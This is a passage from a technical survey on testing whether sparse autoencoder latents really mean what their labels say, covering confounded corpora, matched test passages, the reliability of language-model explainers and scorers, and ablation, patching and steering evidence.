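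A missing latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) mentions an SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. The paper's own SAEs, trained only on medical questions, explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. Some of that gain may come from the questions' uniform format, which leaves fewer features to learn.

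Another option is to train the SAE on text generated by the network, so that no input is foreign to the network. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried this on Pythia 2.8B in *FaithfulSAE*. When they trained SAEs from two different seeds, 29% of latents matched, compared with 13% to 22% when the SAEs were trained on collections of instructions, which Pythia had not been trained to follow. In four of five other models, however, ordinary web corpora gave more stable latents than self-generated text. Self-generated text also has a drawback for testing the "legal language" latent, because a network that learned law and formality together would probably produce them together too.

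### Whether features generalise

Some studies have kept the latents fixed and changed the data, as the procedure requires. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected latents on one set of reading-comprehension questions, where the best latents were about 80% accurate and a linear probe was about 90% accurate. They then tested the selected latents and the probe on other kinds of question.

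Several latents and the probe did well on equations, some of which contained an unknown variable. On questions about a celebrity's age, a few latents did well but the probe did badly. The latents also did badly on yes/no questions about a passage. The SAE for an earlier layer did contain latents that worked on the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on the original questions had picked others. When a latent fails on new data, it is worth searching part of that data for a better one and testing that one on the rest.

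*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found similar variation in latents for detecting machine-written text. Some worked across many subjects, while others worked only on one subject or on text from certain language models. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes poor performance on unfamiliar data to shortcuts that SAEs learn in training. Its remedy, masking during training, improved the results by only 1.5% to 2.4%, so the shortcuts that masking removes are probably a small part of the problem.

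### How different two web corpora are

Another web corpus is often the most convenient new source, but it may not differ much from the original. Many web corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and differ mainly in how their makers extracted and filtered the text.

The choices made in filtering a web text dataset leave clear traces in the text. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to tell whether a passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It reached about 88% when choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, a task on which two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. The model relied partly on formatting. Its three-way accuracy fell to 72% when line breaks, list markers and similar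 features were removed, and to 66% when another language model rewrote the passages with as little formatting as possible.

Corpora that a classifier can tell apart may still contain many of the same documents. *Zyda-2* (2024) combined four collections and found that removing duplicates across them eliminated about 13% of the documents. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), half of the distinct documents in OpenWebText are also in the Pile, which used OpenWebText as a source. The overlap depends heavily on the pair of corpora. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that the Arabic part of CulturaX shares 9.16 billion tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24.

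Neither kind of measurement shows whether law and formality coincide as often in the new corpus as in the old one. To find out, a researcher could read 200 formal passages from each corpus and count those about law. If the share about law falls only from 90% to 85%, the new corpus will barely test the label. If it falls to 20%, the new corpus is useful for testing the label, provided the researcher first removes documents that also appear in the old one.

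### Building inputs that separate law from formality

If no existing corpus separates two concepts well enough, the researcher can collect or write passages that do. Four kinds of passage are enough to distinguish the main explanations.

| Passage | If the latent follows law | If it follows formality | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion | Active | Active | Active |
| Tenant's angry message about an eviction | Active | Silent | Silent |
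| Diplomatic letter | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Casual message about the weekend | Silent | Silent | Silent |

A latent may need both legal content and formality to activate, and a researcher who tested only the tenant's message would mistake it for a formality detector. Average activity also shows how much each property contributes. Suppose another latent averages 8 on court opinions, 2 on tenants' messages, 7 on diplomatic letters and 1 on casual messages. Formality adds 6 and legal content adds 1, regardless of whether the other property is present, so this latent mostly follows formality.

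The four kinds of passage should differ only in subject and style. A court opinion and a casual message usually also differ in length, layout and vocabulary. One solution is to write matched pairs, for instance by retelling an eviction judgment as an angry message and a casual message about a trip as an official itinerary. Layout needs particular care. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 1,000 prompts on 27 ready-made SAEs. For every prompt, changing the context or wrapper around it shifted the active latents more, on average across the SAEs, than small edits to its wording did. A language model can write the pairs quickly, but they would all share its habits, so some real passages, such as posts from a legal-advice forum, are a useful check.

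Separating the concepts also matters for training a replacement. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly two concepts can correlate before methods start to confuse them. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and added a hidden common cause to control how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained probes and several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely the best feature for each concept tracked it.

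Most methods got worse once the correlation between two concepts rose above 0.5, including probes, which had the correct labels for every sentence. One type of SAE, trained on differences between pairs of texts, stayed reliable until the correlation reached 1. In principle, a few examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them, so the failures at correlations below 1 come from the methods. Mueller and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for correlates of the concept they are studying.

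Generated sentences are simpler than real text, so a correlation of 0.5 between formality and legal topic is only a rough guide, but the court-heavy corpus is far above it, at 0.90. In a new training set where half the passages are formal, the correlation would fall to 0.5 if three quarters of the formal passages and one quarter of the informal ones were about law.

### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

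The most thorough use of constructed inputs so far is on latents that researchers had linked to reasoning by comparing activity on step-by-step solutions with activity on other text. But the solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore", much as court opinions contain a lot of formal prose.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most strongly into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became noticeably more active.

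That range includes small effects, where average activity rose by only 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 main combinations, average activity rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, in between 23% and 66% of latents. Smaller rises are weaker evidence against a latent being a reasoning detector, because even a good detector might respond slightly to "therefore".

Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the latents that had not activated on inserted words. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated a hypothesis about what each latent detected. It had up to ten rounds to find two kinds of counterexample, three of each: text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half its maximum on the original solutions, and paraphrases of real reasoning that left it below 5% of that maximum. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases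 like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

A targeted search for failures will find some in almost any imperfect detector, so zero out of 248 doesn't show how often these latents are wrong on ordinary text. Running the same search on latents with an undisputed meaning, such as French text, would make the result easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many latents. The result is strong evidence against the usual way of choosing reasoning features but weaker evidence about what the networks represent.

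They offer a reason why SAEs might be biased toward such cues. Suppose the word "wait" contributes 1 unit along a single direction, while the reasoning itself varies between passages and spreads the same total energy over 100 directions, with about 0.1 units along each. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.3 from every latent's activity leaves 0.7 units of the cue but less than 0.3% of the reasoning's energy. Legal arguments also vary widely, while phrases like "pursuant to" recur, so a latent that seems to detect law may instead detect these stock phrases. The test passages should therefore include legal messages without those phrases and non-legal messages with them.

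In the later study *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that some latents can pass this kind of test. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over whole passages instead of on single-token activations, and chose a latent for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (abandoning one plan for another). They fixed the latents and thresholds, then tested them on rewritten passages. Some passages kept the reasoning without its usual words, and others kept the words without the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance," which uses "wait" without any backtracking.

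One of the passage-level SAEs detected 66% of the backtracking passages that lacked the usual words, while two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. But one of those token-level SAEs had been the best at detecting reasoning overall on the original held-out passages, so choosing by that test alone would have meant picking a method that failed without the usual words.

### Reading a failure

Suppose the "legal language" latent does not activate on the tenant's message. The latent may detect formality, and its apparent link to legal language may be an artefact of the corpus. It may instead be a real feature with a narrower domain, such as formal legal writing. The message may also be too unusual for the network to process normally, or the latent's activation may have fallen just below a cutoff. The other test passages help to distinguish these explanations.

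| Explanation | New court opinions | Diplomatic letters | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of formality | Active | Active | Rewriting a letter casually silences the latent |
| Narrower feature | Active | Silent | Another latent responds to informal legal messages |
| Strange inputs | Active if written normally | Depends on the latent | The network predicts the messages unusually badly |
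| Missed cutoff | Active | Silent | The latent's value on the messages is just below the cutoff |

The diplomatic letters are the most informative, because only a formality detector should respond to them consistently. Without them, the test could not distinguish an artefact from a narrower feature. If the feature is narrower than claimed, the researcher can change the claim to "active on formal text about law" and test that on new passages.

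The researcher can check whether the messages are strange inputs for the network by comparing how well it predicts the next token in them and in ordinary text. The number of active latents may also help, because *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that adding typos to a text increased the number of different latents that became active. If the latent becomes active once the researcher corrects the tenant's spelling, the problem was the spelling. The researcher can also train a new probe on some of the informal messages. If the probe can identify which of the others are about law, the network has the information and the latent misses it.

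Cutoffs matter most for TopK SAEs, where a latent's cutoff depends on the other latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that latents in these SAEs can become inactive even when a rewrite preserves the text's meaning, especially if they are rare or rank close to the cutoff. Checking a latent's value before the cutoff is applied shows whether this happened.

A latent that is inactive on everything from the new source can also look better than it is, because it will correctly reject the diplomatic letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a feature can reject unfamiliar inputs correctly and still be poor at detecting its concept. The rejection is therefore evidence in the latent's favour only if the latent is active on legal passages from the same source.

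## Checking the language models that label and score features

Writing matched passages for one latent can take hours, and an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents. Researchers therefore leave most of this work to language models. An explainer describes each latent, and a scorer tests the description. The two usually see text from the same corpus and may be the same model, so they can share a mistake that lets a wrong description score well.

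### Four ways to score a description

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four common ways of testing an explainer's description, including simulation, detection and fuzzing. In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's activity on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In detection, the scorer reads a mixture of passages and predicts which ones activate the latent, and the score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. In fuzzing, the scorer reads activating passages with some words marked, not all of them correctly, and judges whether the marked words fit the description.

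Purity works in the opposite direction. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept (0, 1 or 2), and the researcher drops the unclear cases and ranks the rest by the latent's activity, highest first. For each passage that expresses the concept, the researcher calculates the share of passages up to and including that one that express it, then averages these shares. If only the first and third of three passages express the concept, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is their average, 0.83.

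Fuzzing is the least useful of the four for checking a boundary between passages. It tests which words matter within passages that activate the latent, so it cannot find passages that fit the description but don't activate the latent.

### How an easy test rewards a wrong label

In van der Ben and colleagues' main set-up, the explainer received the ten passages that activated the latent most strongly. Detection also used the ten strongest passages as positive cases, with ten random passages that did not activate the latent as negative cases. The strongest passages are far from the boundary, and random non-activating passages usually are too.

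On the court-heavy corpus, this test would give a wrong label a perfect score. Suppose the latent detects formality, but its ten strongest passages are all court opinions, so the explainer labels it "legal language". The random passages where the latent doesn't activate are all informal, and no informal passage in that corpus is about law. A scorer that correctly judges whether each passage contains legal language will therefore predict the latent perfectly. The table shows how the label's detection score depends on the test passages.

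| Test passages | Label "legal language" | Label "formal writing" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest and ten random silent passages | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random active and random silent passages | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers of court opinions, diplomatic letters, tenants' messages and casual messages | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Sampling active passages at random helps only a little, because nine in ten of those passages are still court opinions. The test clearly distinguishes the two candidate labels only when it includes near misses, passages that fit one label but not the other.

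Even near misses can fail to expose a wrong label if the explainer and the scorer make the same mistake. If both classify any solemn official prose as legal, the explainer will write "legal language" and the scorer will count a diplomatic letter as legal. Using one model for both jobs makes this more likely, but two different models can also make the same mistake.

Van der Ben and colleagues' results provide a partial test of whether language models score descriptions from related models more highly. Gemini Flash scored descriptions written by itself and by GPT-4o mini, and gave GPT-4o mini's slightly higher average simulation scores (0.75 against 0.74 on one network and 0.71 against 0.67 on the other). These scores show no sign of bias towards Gemini Flash's own descriptions. However, Gemini Flash was the only scorer, and a misreading shared by both explainers and the scorer would have raised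 both averages.

### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

The main purpose of van der Ben and colleagues' study was to find out whether a feature keeps its score when incidental choices change. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model, with roughly 250 features in most conditions. They varied four things in turn:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code);
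- the draw, with five random selections of ten passages from a feature's 100 strongest;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

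If the variance in scores is 0.03 between features and 0.01 between repeated scores for the same feature, the ICC is 0.75. The researchers call that good and anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
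| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores were mostly stable when the wording changed, but none was reliable across draws. A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may respond to only one kind of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of mostly general text.

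The choice of pipeline also mattered more than the type of SAE. The researchers compared three SAE designs and divided the variance among the four pipeline choices and the design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the design for 2%. The design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. In every case, at least one pipeline choice alone accounted for more of the variance than the design did, which is a fairer comparison than adding up all four pipeline choices. The percentages are approximate because the researchers did not test every combination of choices.

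Many researchers use these scores to pick out the best features, but the top ten changed almost completely between draws. On Pythia, the top-ten lists from two draws shared, on average, fewer than one feature for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.4. When only the wording changed, the lists for detection shared about nine.

A feature's detection ranking can change easily, partly because the test is so short. With ten positive and ten negative passages, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.05. That is about the standard deviation of scores across features on a single draw, so one answer can move an average feature well up the ranking.

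### Why similar descriptions can get different scores

Checking whether the descriptions change does not reliably detect unstable scores. On five draws, the explainer gave one Pythia feature almost the same description, "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the description hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the passages used for scoring.

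The average scores suggest that some of the variation between draws was not specific to individual features. Across all features, the mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two different networks are unlikely to produce such similar patterns independently, so something in the scoring procedure probably changed from draw to draw and affected all features alike. For example, a shared random seed may have selected passages of the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. The algebra feature's scores roughly follow these averages.

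Such a shift lowers the ICC without changing the order of the features. Removing it would still leave simulation unreliable, with an ICC of roughly 0.1 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus (estimated from the published means and standard deviations). The lists of top features also changed almost completely, which a common shift can't explain. The shift is still a good example of a shared artefact, because a researcher who ran a single draw on both networks would have seen their averages agree closely.

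The correlation between a score and any fixed property of the features can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Detection scores on Pythia have an ICC of 0.18 across draws, which limits the correlation to about 0.42. However well detection is designed, scores from a single draw can't accurately show which features have good descriptions.

A highly reliable score can still be invalid. For example, the label "legal language" in the first row of the earlier table would score 1.00 on every draw from the court-heavy corpus, even though it is the wrong label. Van der Ben and colleagues say that they tested only reliability.

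### When the average is stable but the latents are not

Chanin's audit of SAEBench, the benchmark suite used in the earlier tests on shuffled and random SAEs, seems at first to contradict these results. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same ready-made SAE. The interpretability score, which uses an explainer and a scorer, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004, even though each run tested a new random set of 1,000 latents. Using the same 1,000 latents in every run reduced the standard deviation to 0.002.

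The two studies are compatible because Chanin measured an average over many latents. If errors on different latents are independent, an average over 1,000 of them is about 32 times as precise as a score for one. A standard deviation of 0.002 for the average is therefore consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a single latent. A benchmark can be very repeatable for a whole SAE and still provide little information about the particular latent someone wants to defend.

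The average interpretability score is also a poor way to distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four SAEs of deliberately different kinds, saved 28 checkpoints of each, and, for every benchmark, divided the spread between the SAEs by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error and between 5.4 and 6.6 for a probing benchmark built from 113 datasets, but only 1.8 for the interpretability score. At a ratio of 1.8, choosing the best SAE from one checkpoint is close to guessing. In a second comparison of four very similar SAEs, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 measures separated the designs better than chance, and the interpretability score was not one of them.

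To test validity, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. At the usual setting, probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with how well the SAEs recovered those features. A benchmark that removes misleading correlations from a probe did much worse, ranking a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin could not check the interpretability score this way, because artificial features have no text for a language model to describe, so the score's repeatability is much better established than its validity.

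### Failures that the scores miss

One way to test validity is to compare the scores with human judgement. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps experts find faulty latents and descriptions, and tests it on 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the descriptions, and Llama also scored all of them. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting latents into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy" (responding to unrelated examples). A classifier then extended each expert's judgements to the remaining latents.

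Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents. A rule based only on automatic scores recognised 10% of the noisy latents and classified 58% of them as well explained. The individual experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy latents. But they were stricter in general and recognised 55% to 75% of the well-explained latents, compared with 84% for the rule.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of automatic scoring. The rule's cut-off for a good description was an average score of 0.35, but guessing gives 0.5 on these scores, so a stricter cut-off might have caught more noisy latents. The reference set also has a weakness as a standard for judging language models, because it was partly the work of a language model. One of the researchers labelled it with Claude Opus 4.8 and read the model's reasons before settling on each answer.

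The experts' own labels were much more accurate than those the classifier extended from them. Averaged over the categories, accuracy was 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1 for the experts' direct judgements and 0.23 to 0.29 for the extended labels. Combining all three experts' sessions gave 0.62 for the whole reference set. A small human sample is therefore good for estimating how often the automatic labels are wrong, but risky for relabelling thousands of latents.

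The most instructive case for boundaries was a pair of latents, one that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and one that responded to "state". Each description was accurate when read alone. An expert noticed only by comparing the two that the first latent covered the "sta" words except for "state", an exception with no conceptual basis. Random negatives would seldom include "state", so a detection test would probably have missed the exception.

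### Judges from different developers

Recent studies of language models as judges suggest that using several models from different companies does less to correct one scorer's errors than one would expect. However, these studies tested other tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers, rather than scoring latents.

Using several copies of one model as judges is the weakest option, because the copies tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made of copies of one small model, and about 0.7 for a stronger model. Errors were still not independent when juries mixed model families but gave every judge the same prompt.

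Language models from different developers can still make the same errors. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models barely changed these correlations on the main dataset.

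An older and broader comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find that models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or an architecture, or were similar in size. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different developers. Together, the studies suggest that using models from different developers is worthwhile but may help little if both are frontier models.

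*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found some of the highest correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate how much the models share a flaw, because even forecasters who reason well and independently will be wrong together when an unlikely event happens. Unlikely events can't explain shared errors in judging whether a letter is about law, since the answer is already in the text.

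A better way of combining the judges' votes can't recover information that the judges don't have. All nine judges that Kohli tested were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when given the correct answers.

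Pairing strong and weak models is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so their votes should count for less, and they are more useful for flagging passages that a person should read. Using several scorers also doesn't correct a bad choice of passages, since even perfect judges would approve the label "legal language" on the easiest test above.

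### A protocol for labels and scores

These steps apply to a single latent or to a whole SAE, and the usual rules for held-out passages apply throughout.

1. Give the explainer examples from the whole range of activity. Kim and colleagues divided each latent's active passages into four bands in DECODE and took five from each. This can make descriptions too broad, so the explainer should also see a few similar passages on which the latent is silent.

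2. Include near misses in the scoring test. For "legal language", the tenants' messages and diplomatic letters will do. For a latent that responds to "sta" words, they include the words that activate its closest neighbours. At least half the silent passages should be near misses, and the researcher should report results for each kind separately.

3. Use an explainer and a scorer from different families, and test the scorer before using it. People can label 100 of the test passages as legal or not legal without seeing the latent's activity. If the scorer calls diplomatic letters legal, its verdict on this latent is worthless. With two or more scorers, the same labels show how often they make the same mistakes.

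4. Repeat the scoring on several draws, choosing passages separately for each latent so that one random seed doesn't affect them all. If a single draw has a reliability of $r$, the average of $m$ draws has a reliability of $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$, provided their errors are independent. Starting from 0.18, five draws give about 0.52, and it takes 14 to reach 0.75. Longer tests with more passages per draw should reduce that number.

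5. Report enough for someone else to repeat the test. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend naming the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer, and giving at least one measure of stability. The scorer and the source of the negative passages belong on that list too. When testing for significance, count each passage once, however many models judged it. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a difference was significant only because the test treated every vote as independent.

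6. Have people check a random sample of latents without showing them the proposed labels. One DECODE expert read the models' descriptions before the examples and later reversed three judgements, while the two who began with the examples showed no such effect. Each rater should therefore read active and silent passages, write a description and use it to classify new near misses. Only then should anyone compare it with the explainer's label. Two raters per latent are better than one, since the DECODE experts agreed only moderately to substantially. If 80 of 100 sampled labels hold up, the estimated accuracy for the whole SAE is 80%, give or take about 8 points.

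## Testing with interventions and with models whose features are known

A label can predict exactly when a latent is active without explaining how the network uses it. Researchers investigate that use by intervening, or changing activations while the network runs and measuring how the output responds. Interventions can also support a wrong label, so researchers test their methods on artificial data and on networks whose features or algorithms they built themselves.

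### What ablation, patching and steering establish

Ablation removes part of the activations, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering changes an activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher could run a network on "The Colosseum is in" but copy in one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the network then outputs "Paris", that component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

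A patch can also be limited to one direction. If $v$ has length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

It takes the source run's value along $v$ and keeps its own values in every other direction.

For the "legal language" latent, each kind of evidence supports a different claim.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
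|---|---|---|
| A probe detects legal passages | The layer holds information that distinguishes them | Whether the network uses it |
| Steering makes the output more legal | The direction can influence the output on the tested prompts | Whether the network normally uses that direction |
| Patching from a legal passage makes the output legal | The patched part can carry the difference | Whether other parts can carry it too |
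| Ablation makes the output less legal | The output depends on the removed part | Whether the damage is specific to law |

If ablating a component doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the component does nothing, because another component may do the same job. In the earlier system with two interchangeable units, switching off either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels. Associational claims are about what occurs together, and interventional claims are about what happens on average when someone changes the activations. Counterfactual claims are about a single case, such as whether the network would have refused one particular request if an activation had been different. Evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. They annotated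 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half were worded in a way that readers could take as stronger than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper showed that one circuit was sufficient for a behaviour but called it "the" circuit. They attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

They advise stating the quantity measured, the intervention used and the explanations that the evidence doesn't distinguish between. For example, a steering result for the legal latent might read: "On these 50 prompts, adding the latent's direction at layer 12 raised the share of legal replies from 4% to 61%, and formality could explain the increase."

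### When an intervention is independent evidence

The steering test in the table of shared items used a direction and prompts that both came from the court-heavy corpus, so it mixes law with formality as that corpus does.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound of this kind. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts from a balanced set of examples, then from a set of the same size in which about 90% of the examples shared one topic. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction. A score from 0 to 2, combining concept expression, instruction following and fluency, fell from 0.565 with the balanced set to 0.306 with the skewed set. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the confound accounts for the whole loss.

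That repair requires knowing what the confound is. Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps the directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, and it lost only 12% of its score on the skewed data. However, it still needs examples in which the confound appears without the concept, and the court-heavy corpus has few of these because it contains little formal prose on other subjects.

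To separate the two readings of the legal latent, the researcher needs prompts on which they predict different outputs.

| Intervention | If the direction carries law | If it carries formality |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a casual message about the weekend | Still casual, but turns to refunds or suing someone | Still about the weekend, but in stiff official prose |
| Steer a diplomatic letter | Turns to legal matters | Stays on its subject |
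| Ablate the direction in the tenant's message | The network predicts the legal content worse | Little change |
| Ablate the direction in a diplomatic letter | Little change | The network predicts the formal wording worse |

If the direction mixes subject with style, the weekend message becomes both legal and formal, so whoever judges the outputs should rate the two separately.

Long outputs can mislead even a careful judge. If a network learned from text in which formal prose is mostly legal, steering towards formality might produce a formal opening that the network then continues as a contract. The first word after the intervention is better evidence. The researcher can measure how steering changes the odds of "children" over "kids", which differ in formality, and of "sue" over "call" in "I'm going to ... him", which differ mainly in legal meaning. A few hundred such pairs would give a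 usable average. The researcher still needs to compare the results with those from random directions of the same length, since even SAEs with nearly random decoders scored well on causal editing.

A steering test can also hide side effects. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that accepted every inference it was shown, including that Alice is married to Alice because she is married to Bob. Steering raised its accuracy on such contradictions from 0% to 100%. Its other answers were unharmed only because the researchers had switched steering off for those questions. When they left it on, accuracy on valid inferences fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, as the model began to label them contradictions. The steering vector was the difference between the model's successes and failures, which coincided almost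 perfectly with the two possible answers, so it captured the answer "contradiction" and showed no sign of improving the model's logic.

They recommend steering a model on questions it already answers correctly and that have the same possible answers. Unrelated questions, such as trivia, wouldn't reveal the problem, because "contradiction" is never a plausible answer. For the legal latent, the researcher could have the model classify passages as legal or not legal while steering it. If it starts classifying recipes as legal, the direction may only promote the word "legal".

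Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors computed from the same samples with different prompts worked about equally well, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tests on new subjects and genres with 50 held-out prompts, which is a better check of the label. The contrast used to compute the vector also matters. That paper's formality example compares a professional email with a text to a friend, which differ in medium and reader as well as formality.

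### A patch that works through an unused pathway

An intervention can produce the expected output in a way the network never does by itself. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

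Patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third unit, which carries $x$ to the output, does not change. Instead, the patch activates the dormant second unit using the difference between the runs in the disconnected first unit. The result can therefore seem to show where the network stores $x$ when it does not.

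Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs once. They looked for the feature that records which name came first using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. They searched in a block of neurons in layer 8, called an MLP, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. The table shows how much each patch reduced the network's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

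| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Copying all the MLP's neurons slightly increases the network's confidence in the correct name. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

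Makelov and colleagues ran a similar search in the larger GPT-2 XL. They found directions along which patching changed the fact the network recalled, such as the city where a landmark stands, although patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that each such patch has an equivalent edit to the network's weights, which could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

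### Whether it is an illusion

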